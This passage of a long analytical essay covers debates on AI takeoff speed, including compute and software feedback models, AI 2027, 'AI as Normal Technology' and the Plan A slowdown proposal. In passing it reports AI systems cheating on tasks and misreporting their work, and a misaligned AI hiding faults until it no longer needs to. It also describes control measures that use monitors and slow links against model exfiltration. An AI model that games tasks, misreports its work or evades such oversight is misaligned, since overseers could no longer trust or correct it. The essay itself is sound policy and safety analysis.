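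### Whether a company can choose the speed

A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post raised the more basic objection that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because they thought its speed depended mostly on the technology. They thought companies could bring human-level AI forward somewhat, but could only hope that this would make takeoff slower. Someone who replied agreed that nobody can directly choose a slow takeoff and that developers have more control over timelines.

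The commenter nevertheless favoured hurrying, based on a comparison of two possible worlds. In the first, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is very hard. Humanity has a 1% chance of surviving if companies hold back and no chance if they hurry. In the second, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky. Hurrying might raise the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25% with hurrying and 3% without it.

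On these figures, hurrying is the better choice even if the second world has only a 3% chance of being real. But nearly all the calculated benefit depends on the guess that hurrying makes survival there ten times as likely. The comparison also omits worlds where hurrying does harm because people need the years before takeoff.

Suppose there is a third, equally likely world in which takeoff is slow whatever companies do, and the chance of survival is 60% if they hold back and 40% if they hurry. Hurrying still gives the better overall chance of survival, 30% compared with 22%. But if hurrying raises the chance in the second world only from 5% to 20%, holding back is better, at 22% compared with 20%.

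Critics of OpenAI argued that the success of ChatGPT had intensified the race between AI companies. If so, it shortened timelines to human-level AI in a way that made coordination harder, even though Altman had wanted short timelines partly because he thought they would make coordination easier.

### Altman's chip plans

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (2024) accuses him of contradicting his own argument from a year before. If a large supply of computing power makes takeoff faster, he was proposing to create the danger he had warned about. The article predicts that he will never raise the full amount, but even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's global spending on chipmaking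 equipment.

Altman's defenders replied that an overhang consists of chips nobody is using for AI. In their view, companies that put every new chip to work immediately would find faults as they went and leave no stockpile of idle chips for a new algorithm to run on. One defender, who worked on AI chips, added that designers build these chips for particular kinds of model, so a very different AI might not run well on them. Opponents thought that more chips would still make it easier for someone who found a better algorithm to use it on a large scale.

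Fortune (2025) reported that Altman visited a data-centre site in Abilene, Texas, in September 2025 and said that everything OpenAI was building would still be too little to meet demand for ChatGPT alone. The critic who had attacked his chip plans said OpenAI's deals for computing power that year were worth up to $1.5 trillion.

But a company can reassign chips that are already in use. Suppose it has ten million chips and uses one million for research and nine million to serve customers. Once its AI can do research well, it moves half of the chips serving customers to research. It then has 5.5 million research chips, more than five times as many as before. The company would lose revenue, but it might accept that to get far ahead. High demand for chatbots therefore weakens the charge against Altman only if companies would be unwilling or unable to make this switch.

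### The 2025 account of continuous progress

OpenAI restated its position in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

Whether AI progress is sudden or continuous affects what counts as caution. If AI will change suddenly, developers can prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were already dangerous. OpenAI said it had done this in 2019, when it held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, developers learn to make the next system safe by using the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In the company's view, this difference explained why people in the field disagreed about the release of ChatGPT.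 Those who expected a sudden change thought the release was harmful, while those who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn.

Miles Brundage, who reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015 and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputed this history. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his objection that GPT-2's release was already iterative deployment. OpenAI published a smaller version first, and many safety experts appreciated its caution at the time. If Brundage is right, a company can believe in continuous progress and still release its systems slowly.

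He was also worried about the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reports his view that the new page subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes another version of the page, which describes the older approach's caution as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives a single author's views, objects to the word "continuous". Martin had noted in 2020 that "continuous" does not mean slow. OpenAI said that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's world than today's differs from the world of the 1500s, and that AGI would start to transform the world within a few years. If five centuries of change took five years, each month would bring more than eight years' worth. If a legislature took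 a year to pass a law, the law would be a century out of date when it passed, even if the change were continuous.

OpenAI had said when the transformation would start but not how long it would take, so it had not committed itself to five years. This leaves its argument incomplete, because developers can learn from each system in time to improve the next only if the systems arrive far enough apart, and continuous progress doesn't guarantee that.

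The MIRI author also objected to OpenAI's hope that more intelligent AI would help align superintelligence. Like Wentworth, the author feared that the AI might become dangerous before it could help. The author thought OpenAI was responsible for showing that its plan would not kill everyone. OpenAI admitted that its plan remained unproven, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

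Altman had hoped for a slow takeoff but came to expect a faster one. His 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" presents the arrival of superintelligence as an enormous change that people can manage. According to *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (2025), the essay describes a loop in which AI improves research, research produces better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* describes a later interview in which he said takeoff would be faster than he had originally thought and called this "stressful and anxiety-inducing". A faster takeoff would give a company that had chosen its strategy partly to make takeoff slow reason to ask whether the strategy was working.

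### Gradual release with fast progress inside a company

A company can release its systems gradually even if their abilities are growing very quickly. Suppose it releases one model a year, each one level above the last, so the public has models at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 over four years. Inside the company, the best model doubles in level each year, from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. Customers and legislators see steady progress, but by the fourth year the company's staff are working with a system twelve levels above anything outsiders have tried.

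Conversely, AI might improve slowly for three years while a company keeps every new model to itself, then appear to leap forward when the company releases one. Hadshar and Lintz used this to argue for releasing models, since holding them back may only make the eventual jump larger for everyone else.

Gradual release helps society adapt, as Altman hopes, because people can't adapt to a system they have never seen. It may do little about the danger of losing control, which depends on the most capable system in existence, even if only the developer's staff can use it. According to The Decoder, Altman also suggested in the interview about a faster takeoff that OpenAI already had models more capable than its public ones, and said that the technology it used internally was speeding up its research.

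Developers can also learn from using a system internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed and that appeared only after some staff began using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and said the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss, but outsiders could learn from those faults only once OpenAI chose to describe them.

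This gap could widen as AI becomes more dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI said that if a future model were too risky to release widely, the company might limit access to trusted users, or release technologies the model had developed instead of the model itself. Patients could then benefit from a drug designed by a very powerful system, but the public and lawmakers would gain no experience with that system.

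## 2025: Studies of years of progress compressed into months

OpenAI argued in 2025 that progress would be continuous, but did not say how long it would take. Two years earlier, Davidson had built a model in which progress is continuous and very fast. He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take between ten and a billion times as much effective computing power to train as AI able to do 20% of them, most likely about 10,000 times. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If it grows tenfold each year, a 10,000-fold increase takes four years. Davidson's central estimate for the time between the two levels of AI was about three years, partly because AI would speed up the research along the way.

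Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that he had been mistaken to call forecasts like this one "slow takeoff". He compared the forecast to Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours. On a graph of the two kinds of takeoff, he wrote, the gradual one is always ahead of the sudden one because weaker AI has been helping all along. The 2024 forum post that called "slow takeoff" a terrible term had made much the same complaint.

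### The software feedback loop

Davidson later joined Forethought, where he and his colleagues asked what would happen once AI could do all the research at an AI company. In the simplest case, the company's stock of chips stays the same and only its software improves. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and ways of getting more out of a trained model. Better software lets the company run more or smarter AI researchers on the same chips, and they then improve the software again.

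The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day. AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so ten trillion would cover the daily work of 20 million researchers. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

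The returns to research effort, *r*, determine whether the loop speeds up or dies away. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. A similar condition applies to other systems whose output feeds back in as input. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* uses the world economy as an example.

Suppose a company's AI researchers take four months to double the efficiency of its software, which lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, and suppose that twice as many get twice as much done. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much work, so the larger workforce takes eight months. If *r* is 1, it needs twice as much work and takes four months again. If *r* is 2, it needs about 1.4 times as much work and takes about 2.8 months.

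| *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of successive doublings, in months | Software efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 4 times the start |
| 1 | 2 times | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 68 times |

In the last row, growth would become infinite before the end of the fourteenth month. Real software has limits, so *r* must eventually fall below 1.

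Researchers also duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for this with a second number, *p*:

> next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

The table assumes that *p* is 1. If *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 2, each doubling takes 84% as long as the last instead of 71%. So *r* determines whether progress speeds up, and *p* affects by how much.

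Chan and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to estimate that progress could reach ten times its present pace within a year and a half of full automation. They started with a doubling every 4.5 months and assumed that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so nine doublings take about 17 months. The 76% comes from averaged estimates in which twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which means each researcher gets more done when there are more of them. If twice as many researchers only doubled the pace and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

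The estimates of *r* are uncertain. Chan and colleagues took theirs from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by Ho and Whitfill (2025), who blame weak data for much of the disagreement between experts. Their central estimates are above 1 in all three subfields of AI they studied, but the 90% range lies entirely above 1 in only one. They measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period, so some of the progress they credit to better ideas may have come from more chips. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made to a model after its main training, which makes them too low.

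Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the evidence doesn't settle whether software alone could produce runaway growth, but that developers should prepare for the possibility. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher estimated a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI matching people.

### When experiments need more chips

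AI researchers can propose ideas much faster than a company can test them, because many tests require training a model and the number of chips in this scenario is fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that the strength of this objection to rapid progress depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing computing power.

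Economists describe this with a number called ρ. If *L* is the amount of research labour, *C* is the computing power for experiments, and the two start out equally important, then

> research output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that a shortage of either input limits how much the other can add. Davidson used −0.5 in his 2023 model because he thought it fitted the most similar cases in economics. At zero, the formula becomes √(*L* × *C*), and extra labour always helps. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model effectively uses zero, and they call this an important assumption.

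| Research labour, with chips fixed | Output if ρ is −0.5 | Output if ρ is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 4 times | Unlimited |

Under the first assumption, a company could add a billion AI researchers and never get more than four times as much research done. The researchers would soon finish the work that didn't need new experiments and then have to wait for chips.

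Which column is closer to the truth may depend on how large experiments have to be. Suppose a useful test must be 1% as big as the company's largest training run. When that run grows tenfold, each test needs ten times as much compute, so the company can run only a tenth as many with the same compute. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow this way. Better algorithms would not remove the limit by themselves, because they improve the efficiency of small tests and full-size runs in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and AI researchers might become better at it.

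A shortage of computing power would therefore help safety in one respect, by slowing takeoff without anyone having to agree to slow down. Chips are also easier to count than ideas. The shortage would not provide this protection if AI found ways to learn from experiments that need less computing power.

### Three to ten years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden simulated progress after a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They varied how much this AI initially speeds up software progress, from 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 rate, with a median of 8. They also varied *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and the total improvement possible before software reaches its limits, from a million times to ten thousand trillion times.

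| Progress at recent rates | Chance of getting it within a year | Chance of getting it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| 10 years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

These are years of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to computing power. Their simulation holds computing power fixed, so software has to improve at six times its recent rate to deliver three years of progress in one. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, a model that reasons through problems before answering. But the AI in the simulation would already match the best human researchers at the start.

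Davidson and Houlden thought their figures were meaningful only in broad terms. In their view, progress over the year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, might be more than ten times as fast, and would not be thirty times as fast without a fundamentally new kind of AI. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that software would improve more than tenfold before a software intelligence explosion ended. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors agreed with the criticism that the simulation should have covered a wider range of possible limits to software, because those limits are so uncertain. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

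The simulation also includes no pauses for people to understand what the AI systems have done, check that it is safe or consider whether it is legal. Its results therefore show only how fast a company might go without those pauses.

### Chips, factories and who controls them

Software is only one route to an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two more feedback loops. AI could design better chips, which would run better AI. AI and robots could also build more chip factories, and the added chips would run AI that designs better robots.

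| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | Possible improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion times |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and manufacturers | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | A million times |
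| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000 times |

Adding chip technology to software raises the estimated chance of acceleration to about 75%, and adding chip production raises it to about 90%. Davidson and colleagues call these estimates very rough and exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because robots that can build more robots and factories avoid the main form of diminishing returns. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design increases output further.

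The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software and chip design aren't enough, and progress begins at roughly the pace of 2020–2024, then gradually becomes extremely fast as factories multiply. In another, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until factories catch up. Both are intelligence explosions, but they would give researchers very different amounts of time. In a third scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months and shortens the delays in making chips, so there is no lull. Even then, Davidson and colleagues think Bostrom's takeoff of minutes, hours or days is now very unlikely, because training takes months and computing power is limited.

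The kind of explosion also affects who holds power. A software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, and one company might get far ahead because it would need only its own chips and algorithms. If progress also depended on better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could influence it, since they supply essential parts of the chip industry. An explosion that needed new factories would involve many more countries, perhaps including China and the Gulf states, which can build quickly.

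For example, suppose two companies follow the course shown in the first table, but one starts three months before the other. A year after the leader starts, its software is about 1.2 times as efficient as its rival's if *r* is 0.5, 1.7 times if *r* is 1, and eight times if *r* is 2. This supports Bostrom's view that a short lead can become a large one, as long as the rival cannot copy the leader's ideas.

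Cotton-Barratt and Ord had expected a slow takeoff to roughly preserve the existing balance of power. An explosion based on factories might spread power widely, but Davidson and colleagues think it could favour authoritarian governments, which can force through construction and make people save more. In that case, a slower takeoff would reduce the risk that one company takes over but increase the relative power of some dictatorships.

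### A century in a decade

Most of these studies measure how fast AI improves. But Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines what AI that can do research would mean for the rest of science and for politics. The amount of research people do grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year, because each system becomes ten times cheaper to run and companies add 2.5 times as many chips. Total research would therefore grow much faster once AI does as much of it as people.

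In their model, a century of technological progress in ten years requires about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. AI research effort would rise ten-million-fold over that time even if its growth slowed to fivefold a year. Because laboratories, clinical trials and factories would hold some fields back, the researchers raised the requirement from 600 times to 10,000 times, and still thought a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. Mathematics and computer science would probably move fastest, and particle physics and drug development more slowly.

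MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In this timeline, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the US government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within a day.

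The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not. If everything sped up equally, people would think faster too, and the course of events wouldn't change. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People still have to read, argue and persuade one another at the usual speed. Officials serve terms of several years, replacing a company's chief executive can take months, and countries may need years to negotiate a treaty.

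One answer is to align AI first and then ask it to solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, such as searching by hand for drugs that a better AI will soon find, but they think other problems will arrive before AI can solve them. For example, a politician or executive might use moderately capable AI to seize power before anybody has a superintelligent adviser, and would then control the adviser as well.

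For other problems, people have only a short time to agree on a solution. Suppose the United States and China each have a real chance of building superintelligence first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and wealth to a 20% chance of all of it, so both have reason to promise to share. After one of them wins, it no longer has that reason. Countries are also setting rules for autonomous weapons and the use of outer space, and the rules they adopt now could shape what happens during an intelligence explosion.

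### Time measured in decisions

These arguments change what a slow takeoff would have to provide. Earlier writers mostly counted the years a takeoff would last, but what matters for institutions is how much changes while they make a decision. Suppose a government needs two years to recognise a problem and pass a law. At today's pace, the law is two years out of date when it takes effect. If technology moves ten times as fast, the law is twenty years out of date. The government could reduce that to four years by slowing technology to a fifth of that faster speed, or by recognising the problem and passing the law in about five months.

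Institutions that act faster can partly make up for the lack of a slow takeoff. Good AI advisers might help them do so, though officials would still have to understand and trust the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start now by letting civil servants use the best available AI and agreeing on a signal that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A fixed signal might prevent people from dismissing each new step because it is only slightly bigger than the last.

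The pressure to skip human decisions also grows as technological progress speeds up. Three years of progress is about ten doublings of effective computing power. If a company could make that progress in one year, adding a two-week human review after each doubling would stretch the year to about 17 months. Ten years of progress is about 33 doublings, so the same reviews would stretch one year to well over two. A company willing to accept the first delay might refuse the second, though the reviews matter more when progress is faster.

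OpenAI's defenders had argued that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can study more advanced systems. That may be true for experiments, but it is less true of work that only people can do, such as negotiating a treaty or training officials, because a month gives them the same number of hours at any stage. Time before takeoff is worth more for agreeing to share power, because nobody yet knows who will win.

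### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known prediction of a fast takeoff, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues, appeared in April 2025. It is a month-by-month scenario in which an American company automates its own research. According to Davidson and Houlden, its median forecast has about eight months between AI that is superhuman at coding and AI that is far better than people at AI research. Superintelligence in every kind of mental work follows five months later.

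The *AI 2027* forecasters relied less on estimates of *r* than on judging how long people would need to make each advance without help from AI. For instance, if people would need six years for one step and AI makes research nine times as fast on average, the step takes eight months. Davidson and Houlden guessed that this part of the scenario covers about six years of progress at recent rates, and that all thirteen months cover about ten years. They put the chance of an even faster explosion at about 20%, so the scenario is within their range but near the aggressive end.

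A self-assessment of the scenario's 2025 predictions, made in early 2026, concluded that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as forecast. If takeoff were slower by the same proportion, the eight months would become a year, which is still very little time for a government to respond. But people still directed nearly all AI research in 2025, so the accuracy of these predictions is better evidence of when takeoff might begin than of how long it would last.

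### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the main opposing view, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use them, each of which has its own obstacles. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

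On this view, society already has most of the time to adapt that supporters of a slow takeoff want, because hospitals, banks and governments will adopt AI cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. More people will also spend their working day supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence in the usual sense is a useful idea, and think people can control capable AI without solving alignment once and for all. They would rather make society better at withstanding accidents and misuse than restrict who can build AI, because restrictions could concentrate power and leave fewer people working on defences.

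Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a *capability takeoff*, which concerns what AI can do, from an *impact takeoff*, which concerns what it has done to the world. Regulation and slow adoption could stretch the impact takeoff over decades even if the capability takeoff took a year. The report also gives an extreme case where the impact comes suddenly, because rules keep AI from affecting the economy until a misaligned system takes power.

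A software explosion could begin without factories or hospitals adopting AI, because an AI company can use each new system for its own research as soon as it is ready. Ho and Whitfill note that progress could then accelerate before most of the world knew about it. Narayanan and Kapoor offer strong historical evidence that new technology spreads slowly, but that evidence applies less to a company automating its own research. They could still be right if research depends heavily on experiments that cannot be sped up, or if very capable systems remain under control because people give them little authority.

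### Evidence from inside and outside the companies

By 2026 the companies were using AI for much more of their research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in January 2025. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research and development that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Google and OpenAI told the testing organisation METR that they used AI in nearly all their technical work.

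These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research has become. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI does 80% of it instantly. The researcher then finishes a project in 60% of the time, which makes research about 1.7 times as fast. If AI did all the coding instantly, research would be only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. The companies also chose what to count and measured it themselves.

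Independent evidence is mixed. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take human experts. That length doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months from 2024. If the faster trend continued, by mid-2028 AI could do projects that take people several months, but Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

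Doing well on such tasks may not save much time in practice. METR also ran a trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, and it randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so this result is a poor guide to how useful they are in 2026, but it is still a good reason not to rely on researchers' impressions of how much AI helps them.

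Failures also remain common. AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 could not solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solved in hours or days. They cite a July 2026 study of the economics of the feedback loop and conclude that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion but were probably approaching it. If so, the 2026 evidence supports preparing for a software explosion but does not show that one has begun.

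### Christiano's signs of a slow takeoff

Christiano had also predicted that world output would double over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled in one year. This was his definition of a slow takeoff. He expected AI to earn a great deal of money, and spending on it to reach trillions of dollars, before AI took over its own improvement.

Spending has moved furthest in the direction Christiano predicted. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This fits his expectation of an enormous, visible industry much better than Yudkowsky's suggestion that a cheap idea might succeed almost unnoticed.

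The economic results are far behind. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* counts AI's effect as significant when it adds about $5 trillion a year to world output, and treats 5% world growth as a sign that something unusual is under way. In 2026, AI companies' sales were growing fast but were still a small fraction of $5 trillion, and world growth was near its usual 3%, far below 19%.

All three forecasts are consistent with this. Narayanan and Kapoor expected output to rise slowly for decades. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until very near the end. Christiano's slow takeoff may not have started yet, and it could start quickly. If growth doubled every year from 3%, it would pass 19% in the third year. Davidson thought there was more than a 20% chance that world output would at some point double over eight times as fast as it had the time before.

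A software explosion might barely affect economic output at first, because it would be a company improving its own AI. People outside the company would need to know how quickly its algorithms were improving, how much of the research AI was doing, and whether shortages of computing power were slowing that research. In 2026 most of that information was available only inside the companies.

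## 2025–2026: Proposals to slow takeoff deliberately

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised people to push for a slow takeoff, but most of the later debate was about whether one would happen anyway. By 2026 Kokotajlo, who had once written about takeoffs lasting years, expected a fast one unless governments stepped in. His median forecast was that AI would have taken over all AI research by the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, 80,000 Hours podcast). People who accept a forecast like this and still think a slow takeoff is safer need a way to slow AI development down.

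The bluntest way to slow takeoff is a ban. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its statement did not explain how anyone would meet those conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* (2025) counted over 50,000 signatures on the statement, including five from Nobel laureates.

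### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that had produced *AI 2027*, published a much more detailed proposal called *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. It describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and his co-authors present it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

The plan would lengthen takeoff as well as delay it. *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026) says that, without a deal, the forecasters expect only two months between AI that outperforms top human experts and superintelligence. Under Plan A, developers reach the expert level in the mid-2030s and stop there until about 2040. Takeoff would therefore last about five years, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would have called slow.

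Under Plan A, the United States and China would start by declaring their computing power and halting new training runs while they negotiate. Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains the next steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other country's inspectors can enter. The forecasters think governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips, because only a few companies can design or make them and large data centres are hard to hide.

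Neither country would have to trust the other. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) adds that the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government stop them at any time. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

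AI companies would have to publish their training code and algorithms, though they could keep their customers' conversations private. They would also keep secret their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each country would regulate its own companies while seeing what the other's companies were doing. A company would gain little by rushing to a discovery that its competitors could copy at once. Outside researchers could also look for dangerous practices.

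Publishing research also helps anyone who is secretly breaking the deal. One of the plan's authors estimates the size of this trade-off in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026):

| Rule for AI research | Share of progress that secret projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
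| Isolated auditors see everything and publish edited reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors report almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

These are personal estimates. The project prefers the first rule because regulators would have to make detailed technical decisions, and many outsiders could then check them. But if competitors can copy safety research too, companies have less reason to pay for it, so governments would need to subsidise it.

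### How the extra years would be used

Life would still change quickly under Plan A. Economic output would double about once a year, and governments would limit computing power to stop it growing faster. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would have paid work, and the rest would live on a "citizens' dividend" funded by AI. Christiano had judged takeoff speed by economic growth, whereas Plan A is slow in the sense that governments limit what AI can do, even as it transforms the economy.

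During the pause at expert level, the AI systems would do most of the alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working alone could solve alignment in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years if they were aligned and honest.

That creates a circular problem, because people would need trustworthy AI to find out how to make AI trustworthy. Alexander proposes starting with systems that people can control even if they cannot trust them. These would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. The controlled systems would first be used to help make the next systems more reliable. Alexander thinks such measures could contain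 AI at the level of top human experts, but not superintelligence.

Rodriguez asked why developers couldn't fix each fault as it appeared, over a month or two. Kokotajlo replied that a misaligned AI that understands its situation might hide the fault until it no longer needs to. He also expected that developers would have to stop several times and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Four restarts of nine months each would alone take three years.

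Making AI safer may also slow its development directly. For example, some AI systems reason in text that people can read, which makes it easier to catch them planning something harmful. A different design might reason in numbers that nobody can follow but get more done with the same chips. In a race, developers would probably choose the second design. Under a deal, both countries could ban it and use more computing power to make up the difference.

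*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* therefore rejects the idea that a longer slowdown is always better. Five years of studying the right systems, with plenty of help from AI, might reduce the danger more than ten years at a low level of capability. If researchers had spent years on safety before the invention of the *transformer*, the design behind modern language models, they might have had to throw most of that work away. The co-author gives these chances of a great future:

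| What governments do | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Carry out Plan A well for ten years | 95% |
| Limit everyone's computing power for ten years, including for safety research | 50% |
| Do not slow down | 20% |

If these guesses are right, most of the benefit comes from how people use the time. But the figures are one person's judgement, and the 95% assumes that governments do something extremely difficult and do it well. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15% and considers every alternative worse.

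### Why the plan does not go slower

The plan limits the slowdown to about a decade mainly because agreements fail. Alexander points out that the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One of the plan's authors estimates a 50% chance that a slowdown deal would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years. If the risk is the same each year, the chance of failure is 29% after five years and 75% after twenty.

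Combining these odds with those in the table gives about a 58% overall chance of a great future, assuming that the 95% applies only if the deal survives and that a failed deal leaves the world with the same 20% chance as no slowdown. Even if every failed deal ended in disaster, the chance would be 48%, more than twice the chance without a slowdown. These figures leave out secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates about a 20% chance that such projects would overtake the deal or come close enough to force the other side to act.

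A failed deal could be worse than none, because chips built during the slowdown would speed up a renewed race. Critics raised this "overhang" objection against pauses in 2023. The proposed solution is to put the new data centres where their owners could not defend them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips there rather than let its rival take them.

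Building the extra data centres is still risky. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, thinks it is worthwhile only if secret projects are a serious danger and both the inspections and the plan to destroy the chips are reliable. People who doubt this may prefer a complete halt. The project's forecasters partly sympathise, but expect a halt to collapse within about a decade, before anyone has solved alignment.

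### Doubts about a deal with China

The forecasters give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. They expect the leading AI companies to oppose it, but China might welcome a deal because it is behind and a deal would let it catch up.

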